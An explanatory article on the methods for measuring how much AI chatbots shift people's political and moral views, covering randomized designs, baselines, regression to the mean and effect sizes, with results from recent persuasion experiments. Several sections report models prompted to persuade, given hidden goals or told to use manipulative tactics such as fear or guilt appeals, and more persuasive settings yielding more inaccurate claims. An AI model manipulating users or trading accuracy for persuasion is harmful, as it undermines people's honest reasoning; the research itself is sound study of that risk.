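# Measuring how much an AI adviser shifts a person's views

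## What it means to measure an adviser's influence

People now bring political and moral questions to AI systems, and the conversations can change what they think. An AI adviser is any AI system that a person consults while forming a view, whether or not anyone has told it to persuade. Measuring its influence means finding out how much of a change in someone's view it caused. Researchers take most of their tools from psychology, medicine and survey research, above all the randomized experiment. Universities, AI companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have run such experiments on thousands of people at a time.

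In a simple case, a woman taking an online survey reads the claim that her country should build new nuclear power plants, and marks her agreement at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. She discusses the claim with a chatbot for ten minutes. The survey then repeats the question, and she marks 55. Her view has shifted by 10 points. A shift here means the difference between the two measurements, whatever caused it.

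Suppose a person's rating of nuclear power on a slider rises from 45 to 55 after she discusses it with a chatbot for ten minutes. The chatbot may have given her a new reason, but she might also have reached 55 by thinking about the subject on her own for ten minutes. Some of the 10 points may be chance, since few people put a slider in the same place twice, and someone whose first answer was unusually low for her will tend to answer higher the next time (regression to the mean). She may also have guessed that the researchers hoped to see her move, and obliged them, which psychologists call a demand effect. These influences can also work in opposite directions. If she would have drifted down to 40 on her own, the chatbot's effect is 15 points, not 10.

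Her two answers are not enough to separate these possibilities, and adding more people who do the same thing helps only a little. In a study from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 American Democrats and Republicans rated their warmth towards the other party, talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played one of its supporters, and rated their warmth again. Averaging their ratings removes most of the random variation. But because all 500 had the same kind of conversation, it does not remove anything that moved them all in the same direction, such as the effect of thinking about the other party at all, or an obvious guess about the study's purpose.

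A comparison group can change a study's conclusion. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six widely used models of 2025, most of them about policy proposals and about a quarter about travel. After the policy conversations, the spread of people's views had grown by about 0.1 on a 0 to 10 scale, a statistically significant increase (p < 0.01). Measured against the travel group, the increase was no longer significant (p = 0.07). Researchers who had only the before-and-after comparison would probably have reported that chatbots polarize their users, but the comparison with the travel group leaves that question open.

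### Beliefs, attitudes and values

The woman's rating measures one kind of view. A belief is a view of what is true, for instance that new reactors would cut her country's carbon emissions. An attitude is favour or disfavour towards something specific, such as her support for building the reactors. A value is a general standard by which she judges many things, for example that people alive today owe later generations a liveable climate. An adviser could raise her support for reactors by changing her belief about emissions without changing her values.

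Studies use the words "belief", "attitude" and "value" somewhat loosely. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of the experimental literature up to October 2025, lists belief change and attitude change as separate outcomes. Hewitt and colleagues write of changed "beliefs", but most of their questions ask how strongly people support or oppose a proposal, which is an attitude. The looseness matters more when a paper's title refers to values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and others with a control chatbot. Their ratings changed after the conversations with the persuasive chatbot but not after those with the control. This is decent evidence, from a small sample, that the chatbot influenced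 judgements of particular cases, but it leaves open whether the standards behind those judgements changed.

### One person, two possible outcomes

Influence, which statisticians call a treatment effect, is the part of a shift that the adviser caused. For a single person it is a difference between two outcomes:

influence = Y(advised) − Y(not advised)

Y(advised) is the rating she gives after the conversation. Y(not advised) is the rating she would have given at that same moment without the conversation. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923, and Donald Rubin later developed it into a general account of causation. Her first rating, the 45, may differ from Y(not advised) because she gave it ten minutes earlier, before any thinking she would have done anyway.

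Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the influence on a single person. What researchers can estimate is its average over a group, and a small invented example shows how. Suppose it were possible to see both outcomes for four people:

| Person | Y(not advised) | Y(advised) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| B | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| C | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| D | 70 | 60 | −10 |
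| Average | 50 | 55 | +5 |

In reality a researcher sees one number from each row. If people choose for themselves, and C and D happen to be the ones who like asking chatbots about politics, the advised average is 62.5 and the unadvised average is 35. The gap of 27.5 points looks like a huge influence. Yet the adviser actually lowered the ratings of C and D, by 2.5 points on average. The other 30 points are a difference between the two pairs that existed before anyone asked anything:

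27.5 (observed gap) = −2.5 (influence on those advised) + 30 (gap that was there anyway)

Random assignment deals with that last term. There are six ways to pick two of the four people for advice, and they give gaps of −17.5, 2.5, 5, 5, 7.5 and 27.5. If we choose at random, each is equally likely, and their average is 5, the true average influence. With so few people, any one draw can still be far from 5. With thousands, the two groups are nearly alike in everything except the advice, including traits no one thought to measure, so the gap between them is close to the true value.

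Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this design on a large scale. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances. Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chat with an AI about a neutral topic, and they rated the stance again. In the first two studies, the AI persuaders shifted ratings by an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. The calculation adjusts for each person's first rating, which removes much of the noise from differences in their starting views.

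Random assignment balances the groups at the start, but people can leave unevenly afterwards. In those two studies, 4% to 5% of participants dropped out before their second rating, and fewer left the AI and neutral groups than the groups with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's lead over humans with bounds that allow for selective drop-out, and it stayed above zero. Random assignment also doesn't remove a demand effect if the people who got advice could guess the study's aim and the others could not. Which influence a study measures also depends on its baseline, since "not advised" can mean no conversation, an unrelated chat or a web search.

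An average can also hide large differences between people. In the table above, the average is +5, but one person moved up by 20 and another down by 10. Researchers get somewhat closer to the individual by averaging over narrower groups, though each result is still an average over many people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, though they note that people who already agreed had less room to move.

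For a society that thinks through its values with AI help, though, the average effect probably matters most. If a million people each consult a different friend, the friends push in many directions and much of the effect cancels out. If they consult the same few AI systems, a push too small to matter to any one person could move them all the same way. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that widespread reliance on similar systems would produce correlated decisions that no longer reflect the real diversity of people's preferences. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) extends the argument to beliefs and how people justify them. Neither paper measures this risk, and the first acknowledges that differences in how people prompt the systems, or distrust of algorithms, could weaken the effect. Hewitt and colleagues provide some support for the concern, since they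 studied six models from six different developers and found no reliable differences in how the models changed people's views.

### Points and standard deviations

When a study reports influence in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale, 13.9 points means that the average rating ended up 13.9 higher than it would have without the persuasion. It does not mean that 13.9% of people changed their minds. An average influence of 10 points could come from everyone moving by 10, or from a fifth of the group moving by 50 and the rest not moving. Some studies therefore also count how many people change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among participants who first opposed their assigned stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

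The other unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers normally spread around their average. It lets researchers compare results from different scales. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses a common recipe for attitudes: subtract the first rating from the second and divide by the standard deviation of the first ratings. If first ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure, for illustration), an influence of 13.9 points becomes

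13.9 / 25 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations

On an issue where people disagree more, with a standard deviation of 35, the same 13.9 points would come to only 0.40.

Some studies divide the average shift by the standard deviation of people's changes instead of the standard deviation of their ratings. Most people's second answer resembles their first, so changes vary less than ratings do. With a standard deviation of 25 both times and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings, the changes have a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 15.8 points. Dividing the same 13.9-point shift by 15.8 gives 0.88, while dividing it by 25 gives 0.56. Papers may report either result as "Cohen's d", the usual name for an effect in standard deviations. So the values of 0.735 to 1.576 in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* do not by themselves show that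 its chatbot moved people further than the AI persuaders in the British experiments did.

### The person's views and the adviser's words

The discussion so far concerns the person, but a researcher can also measure the adviser's words by recording which arguments it offers, how it frames them and what it omits. This costs less than measuring people, and a developer can do it before releasing a system. Results so far are mixed on whether it can replace measuring people.

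*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both a model's use of manipulative tactics and its effect on people's views. In experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, participants gave a view, then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards, and gave their view again. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. They also told one version to use specific manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive or invent misinformation. A second language model, which the team had checked against human annotators, searched the public-policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. Despite this gap, the two versions did not differ significantly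 in how often they moved people's views on policy questions, and both did so more often than the cards. On health questions, however, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the other did.

Other features of the text track influence much better. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average count accounted for 89% of the variation in influence. When they limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its influence fell by 4.2 points. This suggests that the number of claims matters, but the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims all at once, so the result can't isolate the effect of the claims. Claim counts can be used to estimate influence only because researchers first measured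 how far people's views moved.

### Persuasion-prompted and ordinary advisers

The AI persuaders in the British experiments had instructions to change minds, and Gemini had a hidden goal even in the milder condition. Results from advisers prompted to persuade give some idea of what a campaign or a company could achieve with these systems, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when someone simply asks a question. Research focuses heavily on prompted advisers, partly because of how persuasion is defined. Noels and colleagues define it as an intentional attempt to change someone, and their survey includes only studies in which a language model produced text intended to do this, which excludes ordinary advisers that shift opinions as a side effect.

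AI advisers can shift opinions even when they aren't instructed to persuade. Yale University's press release *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots' plain summaries of historical events, written without such an instruction, influenced readers' social and political opinions. Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to treat the model as a discussion partner, and describe the resulting changes as modest compared with those in earlier work on systems prompted to persuade. That comparison is between separate experiments with different questions and participants, so it supports the claim that systems prompted to persuade have a larger effect better than it supports any estimate of how much larger.

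Ordinary advisers also pose a measurement problem that prompted ones do not. An instruction to persuade sets a direction, so researchers can count movement towards the goal as positive. Without a goal, an adviser that moves half its users up and half down equally has an average influence of zero, even though every user's view changed. To get a direction, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with how citizens' views had changed after organized group discussions of the same proposals. The two sets of changes were positively related, while the travel conversations showed no such relation. Hewitt and colleagues also report that individual views on questions of US politics changed by an average of 0.94 on a 0 to 10 scale. This equals 9.4 points out of 100, but it measures something different from the 13.9 reported for the persuasion-prompted systems, because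 it counts the size of every before-and-after change, including random variation, and does not subtract the change in the travel group.

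## Estimating a shift from ratings before and after advice

Most experiments on AI advisers and opinion combine random assignment with ratings before and after the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025).

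### The design step by step

Participants in these experiments first passed a short writing test and answered some questions about themselves. Software then picked a political issue at random for each person. Participants rated their view of the issue on a three-item scale from 0 to 100 and explained that view in a text box. People randomly assigned to the conversation group then exchanged between two and ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. They could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answered the same three items again.

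Using several items reduces noise. A person may misread one statement or put the slider slightly off, and these slips partly cancel when researchers average her answers. If the items measure the same view and their errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, gives the gain:

correlation for the average of k items = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two answers to a single item. With r = 0.6 and three items, the averaged ratings correlate at 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82.

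Participants rate their own view of the issue. In some studies, they instead say how convincing they found the message, which removes the need for a first rating. Noels and colleagues classify these answers as proxies, because people can find an argument impressive without changing their view.

### What goes wrong without a control group

Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI adviser moderates strong opinions. It recruits people who rate a policy at 80, has them talk with the adviser, and finds that their average rating has fallen to 74. This 6-point fall could have occurred even if the adviser had no influence, so the team can't assume it measures the adviser's moderating effect.

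The cause is regression to the mean. Some of the people who score 80 on a given day hold a view that is usually nearer 70, and happened to answer high. Fewer hold a view nearer 90 and happened to answer low, because there are fewer people that far from the middle. If the average and spread of ratings in the population stay the same, and the relation between first and second ratings is a straight line, then

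expected second rating = mean + ρ × (first rating − mean)

where ρ (rho) is the retest correlation, the correlation between people's first and second ratings when nothing influences them in between. With a mean of 50 and ρ = 0.8, people who first score 80 average 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 on the retest. People who first score 20 average 26.

Across a whole population these movements cancel, so regression to the mean does not change the overall average. It distorts results when researchers recruit people with extreme views or split their results by first rating, which they often do to see whether an adviser can move people who disagree with it. Suppose participants who start at 20 average 40 after a conversation, a change of 20 points. If similar people in a control group average 26 on the retest, the adviser's influence is only 14 points.

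The control group has to have the same range of first ratings as the advised group. Comparing advised people who start at 20 with an unadvised group that averages 50 would bring the problem back.

### Three ways to calculate the influence

With two randomized groups, researchers commonly estimate the influence by comparing the second ratings alone, comparing how much each group's ratings changed, or comparing the second ratings after adjusting for the first.

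In an invented example, chance gives the advised group a slightly higher start:

| | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Advised group | 52 | 64 |
| Control group | 49 | 50 |

The after-scores alone give an influence of 64 − 50 = 14 points, and change scores give 12 − 1 = 11 points. Change scores subtract the full 3-point head start, which assumes that chance differences at the start never fade. The adjusted estimate subtracts only the part expected to remain at the second rating. With ρ = 0.8, that part is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, so the estimate is 14 − 2.4 = 11.6 points.

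All three methods are versions of one formula:

influence = (difference in second ratings) − b × (difference in first ratings)

After-scores use b = 0 and change scores use b = 1. The adjusted method estimates b from the data, usually by regression, and when both ratings have the same spread the best value is ρ. Random assignment makes all three right on average over many repetitions of the study. They differ in how far a single study is likely to land from the truth. If individual ratings have variance σ², the quantity that each method averages has variance

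σ² × (1 + b² − 2bρ)

Putting in b = 0, 1 and ρ gives variance factors of 1, 2(1 − ρ) and 1 − ρ²:

| Retest correlation ρ | After-scores only | Change scores | Adjusted after-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The sample size a study needs is proportional to the variance factor. At ρ = 0.8, a study that needs 1,000 people with after-scores alone would need 400 with change scores and 360 with adjustment. When ρ is below 0.5, change scores are less precise than after-scores alone, because subtracting the first rating adds more noise than it removes. In a large sample, adjustment is never less precise than either alternative, so it is usually the best choice, and Hackenburg and colleagues used it.

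First ratings also help when people leave early. In the *Science* experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when each missing second rating was replaced with that person's first rating, which assumes that nobody who left had changed their rating.

### Whether asking first changes the effect

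Giving a first rating might change how people respond to the advice, but the calculation so far assumes it doesn't. A participant who has just put herself at 45 may stay near 45 to look consistent, or the question may start her thinking about the issue before the adviser does. The question may also reveal the purpose of the study. For these reasons, political scientists long preferred to measure opinions only once, after the treatment.

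Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested whether measuring people's views more than once changes the treatment effect. In six studies, they compared repeated-measurement designs with the usual design, which measures views only once. The effects tended to be the same, and the repeated designs were much more precise. Clifford and colleagues therefore encouraged other researchers to adopt these designs, and many did.

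A larger replication found that asking people for a rating both before and after a treatment, instead of only after, shrank the measured effect by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six known survey experiments on each of three American samples, with 13,163 people in all, and randomly assigned participants in each experiment to give one rating or two. The repeated design gave the smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. For example, in the sample recruited by random selection, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for aid by 8.9 points out of 100 among those asked only afterwards, and by 6.5 points among those asked before and after.

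This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, since six smaller studies could easily miss a 20% reduction. A plausible cause of the shrinkage is that participants want their two ratings to be consistent. Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether their view had changed since the first question, and the shrinkage was about 54% among those who answered correctly and 2% among those who did not. But they asked this after the treatment, which affected how many people answered correctly, so the two groups are no longer properly randomized. Putting more questions between the two ratings did not reduce the shrinkage, and if anything, effects became slightly smaller as the distance grew.

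Adding a first rating also cut the standard error by a median of 41% in the nine comparisons where separate groups received different treatments, which is the usual design in studies of AI advisers. The formula above predicts a 40% cut at ρ = 0.8, since √0.36 = 0.6.

Whether to ask for a rating before the advice depends on the size of the study and the size of the influence. Suppose the true influence is 10 points, ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and asking first shrinks the influence to 8. With 100 people in each group, the typical error (the root mean square, which combines bias and noise) is 3.5 points using after-scores alone and 2.9 using the estimate adjusted for earlier ratings. With 500 in each group, the errors are 1.6 and 2.2, so after-scores alone are more accurate. The errors are equal at 200 people per group. If the true influence is only 2 points and shrinks by the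 same proportion, they are equal at 5,000 per group. This is why Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first for most survey experiments, where effects tend to be small and samples limited.

Experiments on AI persuasion often have thousands of participants and effects near 10 points, so the bias from asking for a first rating may matter more than the noise. If the first question shrank these effects by the same 20%, a reported influence of 10 points would have been 12.5 without it. The 20% figure may not apply, because Jordan and colleagues tested short texts and changes of wording, and a nine-minute conversation could overwhelm people's wish to be consistent or give them more chances to defend their first answer. A team can check by asking only a random half of its participants for a first rating, which is called the Solomon four-group design. The bias is reassuring in one respect,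 because it probably makes published effects too small rather than too large.

### When the same person gets both treatments

Some experiments put each participant through both conditions in turn, so that each person serves as their own comparison. This can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, report that 33 of 83 peer-reviewed studies that cited Clifford and colleagues to justify repeated measurement used this design. In one data set they reanalysed, it cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033.

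The difficulty is carryover, meaning that the first treatment still affects the second rating. Suppose an adviser's influence is 10 points. Half the participants talk with the adviser first and have a neutral chat second, and the other half do the reverse. In the first round the groups differ by the full 10 points. If 6 of those points survive the neutral chat, the groups differ by only 4 in the second round, and averaging the two rounds gives 7. Liu and Zhang put this in general form:

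pooled estimate = true influence + ½ × (carryover from the control − carryover from the treatment)

In the example, this gives 10 + ½ × (0 − 6) = 7. Carryover does not bias the estimate if it is equal in both orders, but a persuasive conversation and a neutral chat are unlikely to carry over equally.

Researchers often test for carryover and pool the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, this test has less power to detect carryover than a test on the first round alone has to detect an influence of the same size. When they added an artificial carryover gap of 0.20 points on a three-point scale to real data, the test missed it. They recommend that researchers give a substantive reason to expect equal carryover and report how large a gap would overturn the conclusion. In studies of AI advisers, the simplest solution is usually to assign each person to only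 one condition, or to use a different issue for each condition.

### How far the models in the *Science* experiments moved people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, so the models they tested are now old. Some people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants counted were 42,357 different people. Averaged over the conditions tested, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the assigned stance, compared with the control group. Among the unmodified commercial models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people the most, by 11.8 points, followed by GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and Grok-3 at 9.1. Part of the shift was still measurable a month later.

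Conversation shifted people's views more than a single message did. A 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. The paper gives these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. Reading a model's arguments is therefore not an adequate substitute for talking with it, but these results don't identify the cause of the difference, since a conversation also takes longer and contains more arguments.

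The team also varied the models. Models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted views by 1.6 points more. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.6. A small study could not have distinguished that effect from zero. Training models to persuade had a larger effect. In the most successful method, a second model scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted influence. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 on two open models. The London School of Economics press release *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes models trained for persuasion as "up to 51 per cent more convincing". That percentage is relative to the original influence, so it amounts to only a few points on the scale.

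Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the most persuasive combinations of all these methods in their data. They used one part of the data to predict which conditions would do best and measured the influence of those conditions in another part. Reporting the best results directly would have exaggerated the influence, because the top conditions in any experiment are partly there by luck (regression to the mean again). The influence averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the stance.

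#### Information and accuracy

Each model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random, that told it how to persuade. The prompt to supply facts and evidence shifted views most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values shifted views less. Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims also shifted views more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

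The most persuasive combinations averaged 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 across all conditions. At 0.3 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which these combinations exceeded the average. This rough calculation assumes that the claims themselves caused the extra shift. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more knowledgeable or stay on the subject.

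A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average claim scored 77 out of 100, and 81% scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate. The more persuasive settings were less accurate. The share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% with the prompt for facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

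The experiments give some evidence that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, its influence did not rise, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The team also found no sign in the rest of the data that inaccurate claims added influence after accounting for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many claims quickly may make false ones because it runs out of true ones.

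### What the average leaves out

The effects in the *Science* experiments are averages, which miss opposite movements that cancel out. Suppose ratings are centred on 50 in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 25, and an adviser moves every user by exactly 10 points, half of them up and half down. What happens to the spread of opinion depends on who moves which way (ignoring the ends of the scale):

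| Direction of movement | Standard deviation without advice | Standard deviation with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the person's view | 25 | 26.9 |
| Away from the middle | 25 | 33.5 |
| Towards the middle | 25 | 18.1 |

Researchers can detect the last two cases by comparing the spread of second ratings in the advised and control groups. The first is much harder to detect because a large movement in both directions changes the standard deviation by less than 2 points.

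Tracking only people with extreme first ratings is a poor substitute for this comparison, because their ratings drift towards the middle even without the adviser's influence. Other people's ratings drift outwards to replace them, so the overall spread stays at 25. Following only the extremes could therefore make an adviser appear to reduce polarization when it has no effect.

If researchers can predict who will move which way, they can measure the two movements separately. Jordan and colleagues did this with a message saying that Democrats tend to support imports of prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tend to oppose them. In an overall average, a rise in support among Democrats would cancel a fall among Republicans, so they measured the gap between the parties. Among people in their randomly selected sample who were asked for their views only afterwards, the message widened the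 gap by 12.5 points. An AI adviser that mentions which party supports a proposal could have a similar effect.

People can also become less sure of an opinion without changing it. Someone may rate their agreement with a policy at 70 both before and after a conversation, but go from nearly certain to seriously doubtful. An agreement scale would show no shift, though the doubts might make them easier to persuade later. To detect this, researchers have to ask people how confident they are as well as what they think.

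*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 participants. GPT-4 had instructions to strengthen or weaken each person's stated view on issues such as housing and immigration, and a third group had a non-political conversation. The conversations consistently reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, but there was no evidence that GPT-4 could increase it. One possible reason is that people who are already confident have little room to become more so, which would make any strengthening hard to detect. People may also have already heard most of the arguments for their own side, while GPT-4 could still offer new objections.

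## Choosing what the advised person is compared with

The calculations so far subtract a control group's ratings from an advised group's, so the result depends on what the control group did in the meantime. Suppose that people who discuss nuclear power with a certain adviser end up at 61 out of 100 on average. Researchers also randomly assign similar people to five alternatives (all numbers invented):

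| Baseline | Average rating afterwards | Adviser's influence relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50 | +11 |
| Web search | 58 | +3 |
| Another AI adviser | 60 | +1 |
| Talk with a well-informed friend | 63 | −2 |
| AI arguing against nuclear power | 41 | +20 |

The adviser has a large effect compared with no information, almost none compared with its rival, and a negative one compared with the friend. All five results can be true at once, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the effect of the chatbot".

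Something similar happened in a loneliness experiment that Ben Tappin, a co-author of the *Science* persuasion experiments, describes in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026). People spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking with GPT-3 or with a stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. So the chatbot looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. Tappin considers the study imperfect, partly because no group spent time with friends and family.

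### People who get no advice

The simplest baseline is no contact, where people answer the questions twice and do nothing in between. Comparing against it shows how the adviser affects someone who would otherwise have ignored the subject. The measured effect includes everything that comes with a conversation, such as spending ten minutes thinking about the issue and guessing what the researchers want.

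A control group can be affected even if it receives nothing. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, the control group received no treatment but knew they were on a waiting list for it. Therabot's users improved more over four weeks. But as Tappin points out, other research suggests that being on a waiting list can make symptoms worse, which would exaggerate Therabot's benefit. Publicity for the trial suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapists, although the trial did not compare it with any.

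An unrelated chat, such as the travel conversations that Hewitt and colleagues used, is a stricter baseline. Both groups spend time talking with an AI, so novelty, effort and mood should be similar. The difference between the groups shows the effect of discussing this issue rather than another topic, though it still includes the effect of simply thinking about the issue.

Using a control group that reflects privately also removes some of that effect, because its members have to think about the issue too, but without help. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline in an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Participants rated their view of feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). The control group then recorded a short audio message about their views, while the others spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One version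 of the model had instructions to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, another had instructions to maintain that it has gone too far, and a third had no assigned position. None had instructions to persuade.

Compared with the people who made a recording, the "not far enough" version moved ratings by −0.96, the "too far" version by +0.38, and the version without a position by −0.37, or 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. The last result is the most relevant to ordinary advisers. It's unlikely to come just from putting one's views into words, since the control group did that too. But a short recording takes less thought than a ten-minute conversation, so this comparison removes only part of the effect of reflection. A ten-minute writing exercise would be a closer match. The experiment also covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

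### Texts, search engines and other people

A static text is the natural baseline for deciding whether a conversation is worth having, because it costs less and is easier to check. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o influenced people about two thirds as much as a conversation with it did.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found no advantage for conversation over reading a list of arguments. Walter ran two trials of a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The second trial, on immigration, had 838 participants according to the paper, although the groups it shows add up to 847. Some chatted with the AI, some chatted with another participant who could earn a $1 bonus for changing their opinion, and some read the same list of arguments that the AI and the human persuaders had. Afterwards,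 no two groups differed significantly in their distance from the middle of the scale.

Walter concludes that the AI performed on a par with the humans and the text. The result is also compatible with a modest difference that the sample was too small to detect. After adjusting for first ratings and other factors, both chat groups were about 0.13 scale points further from the middle than the readers, a marginally significant gap which suggests that, if anything, the text worked best.

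The trial gives much weaker evidence that any of the three treatments worked, because it had no untreated group. Walter reports that all three reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, but this figure compares people with their own earlier answers. The trial also excluded everyone who first chose the middle option, so regression to the mean alone would probably have moved some of the others towards it. The human persuaders also moved towards the middle, which hints at this effect. Their average distance from it fell from 1.87 to 1.75, and they did not differ significantly from the people they were trying to persuade. However, they aren't a proper control group, because they had seen the arguments and had been making the case for the middle.

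Web search is a better baseline for people who are looking for information anyway. Tappin summarizes two experiments that randomly assigned people to explore a topic with a chatbot, search the internet themselves, or do neither. The first covered US crime rates and vaccine safety. The second tested more advanced chatbots with people in Britain and covered more topics, including climate change and immigration. In both, the chatbot and search groups had more accurate views than the group that did neither, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the chatbot and search groups. This suggests the chatbots helped people who would not otherwise have looked anything up, but made little difference to people who would have searched.

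These experiments measured the accuracy of people's beliefs, so they don't show that chatbots and search influence attitudes equally. Chatbots and search are also becoming more alike, because search engines now show AI-written summaries and many chatbots search the web. A team that uses search as a baseline has to decide whether to turn the summaries off.

Expert sources are a harder test for chatbots. Tappin cites a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots with material from bodies such as the World Health Organization. In some experiments, chatbot users ended up with beliefs at least as accurate as those of people given the expert material, and in others their beliefs were less accurate. Most of the experiments used older versions of ChatGPT, so current systems may do better.

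If the baseline is a human adviser, the effect could be very different depending on whether that person is a stranger who wants a $1 bonus, a close friend or an experienced canvasser. People may also react to the prospect of talking with a human. In Walter's trial, participants in the human group knew beforehand that they would talk with a person. Their feelings towards people with opposing views already differed from the other groups' before any conversation began, though their opinions on immigration did not. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the first ratings before they tell anyone which kind of adviser they will get.

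### Another AI as the baseline

Comparing advised people with people who talk to a neutral AI seems ideal for isolating the effect of persuasion, since both groups discuss the same subject with the same kind of system, but it is difficult to make the AI neutral. In Walter's first trial, 811 Americans discussed US support for Ukraine for up to six minutes, either with the chatbot that argued for the middle position or with one that the paper calls neutral. But the "neutral" chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and leave more confident in their view.

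People who talked with the depolarizing chatbot moved 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than people who talked with a chatbot that tried to keep their views in place. Walter sensibly chose this baseline to avoid counting the effect of simply discussing Ukraine. But the baseline chatbot may also have shifted people's views, so the 0.39 points could partly reflect its influence.

The trial offers some evidence that the validating chatbot did not drive people apart. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points in the depolarizing group and did not change in the validating group. But the trial excluded people who started in the middle, so some drift back towards the middle would be normal even without a conversation. The validating chatbot may have prevented that drift, which would also have left the gap unchanged. A third group that answered twice without a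 conversation would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Even an AI with no instructions to favour a side can move people, as the version without a position did in the experiment on feminism. Subtracting the three estimates from one another shows what Frantzi and colleagues would have found with a different baseline:

| Version of the AI | Compared with a recording | Compared with the AI without a position | Compared with the "not far enough" AI |
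|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | −0.96 | −0.59 | – |
| No position | −0.37 | – | +0.59 |
| "Too far" | +0.38 | +0.75 | +1.34 |

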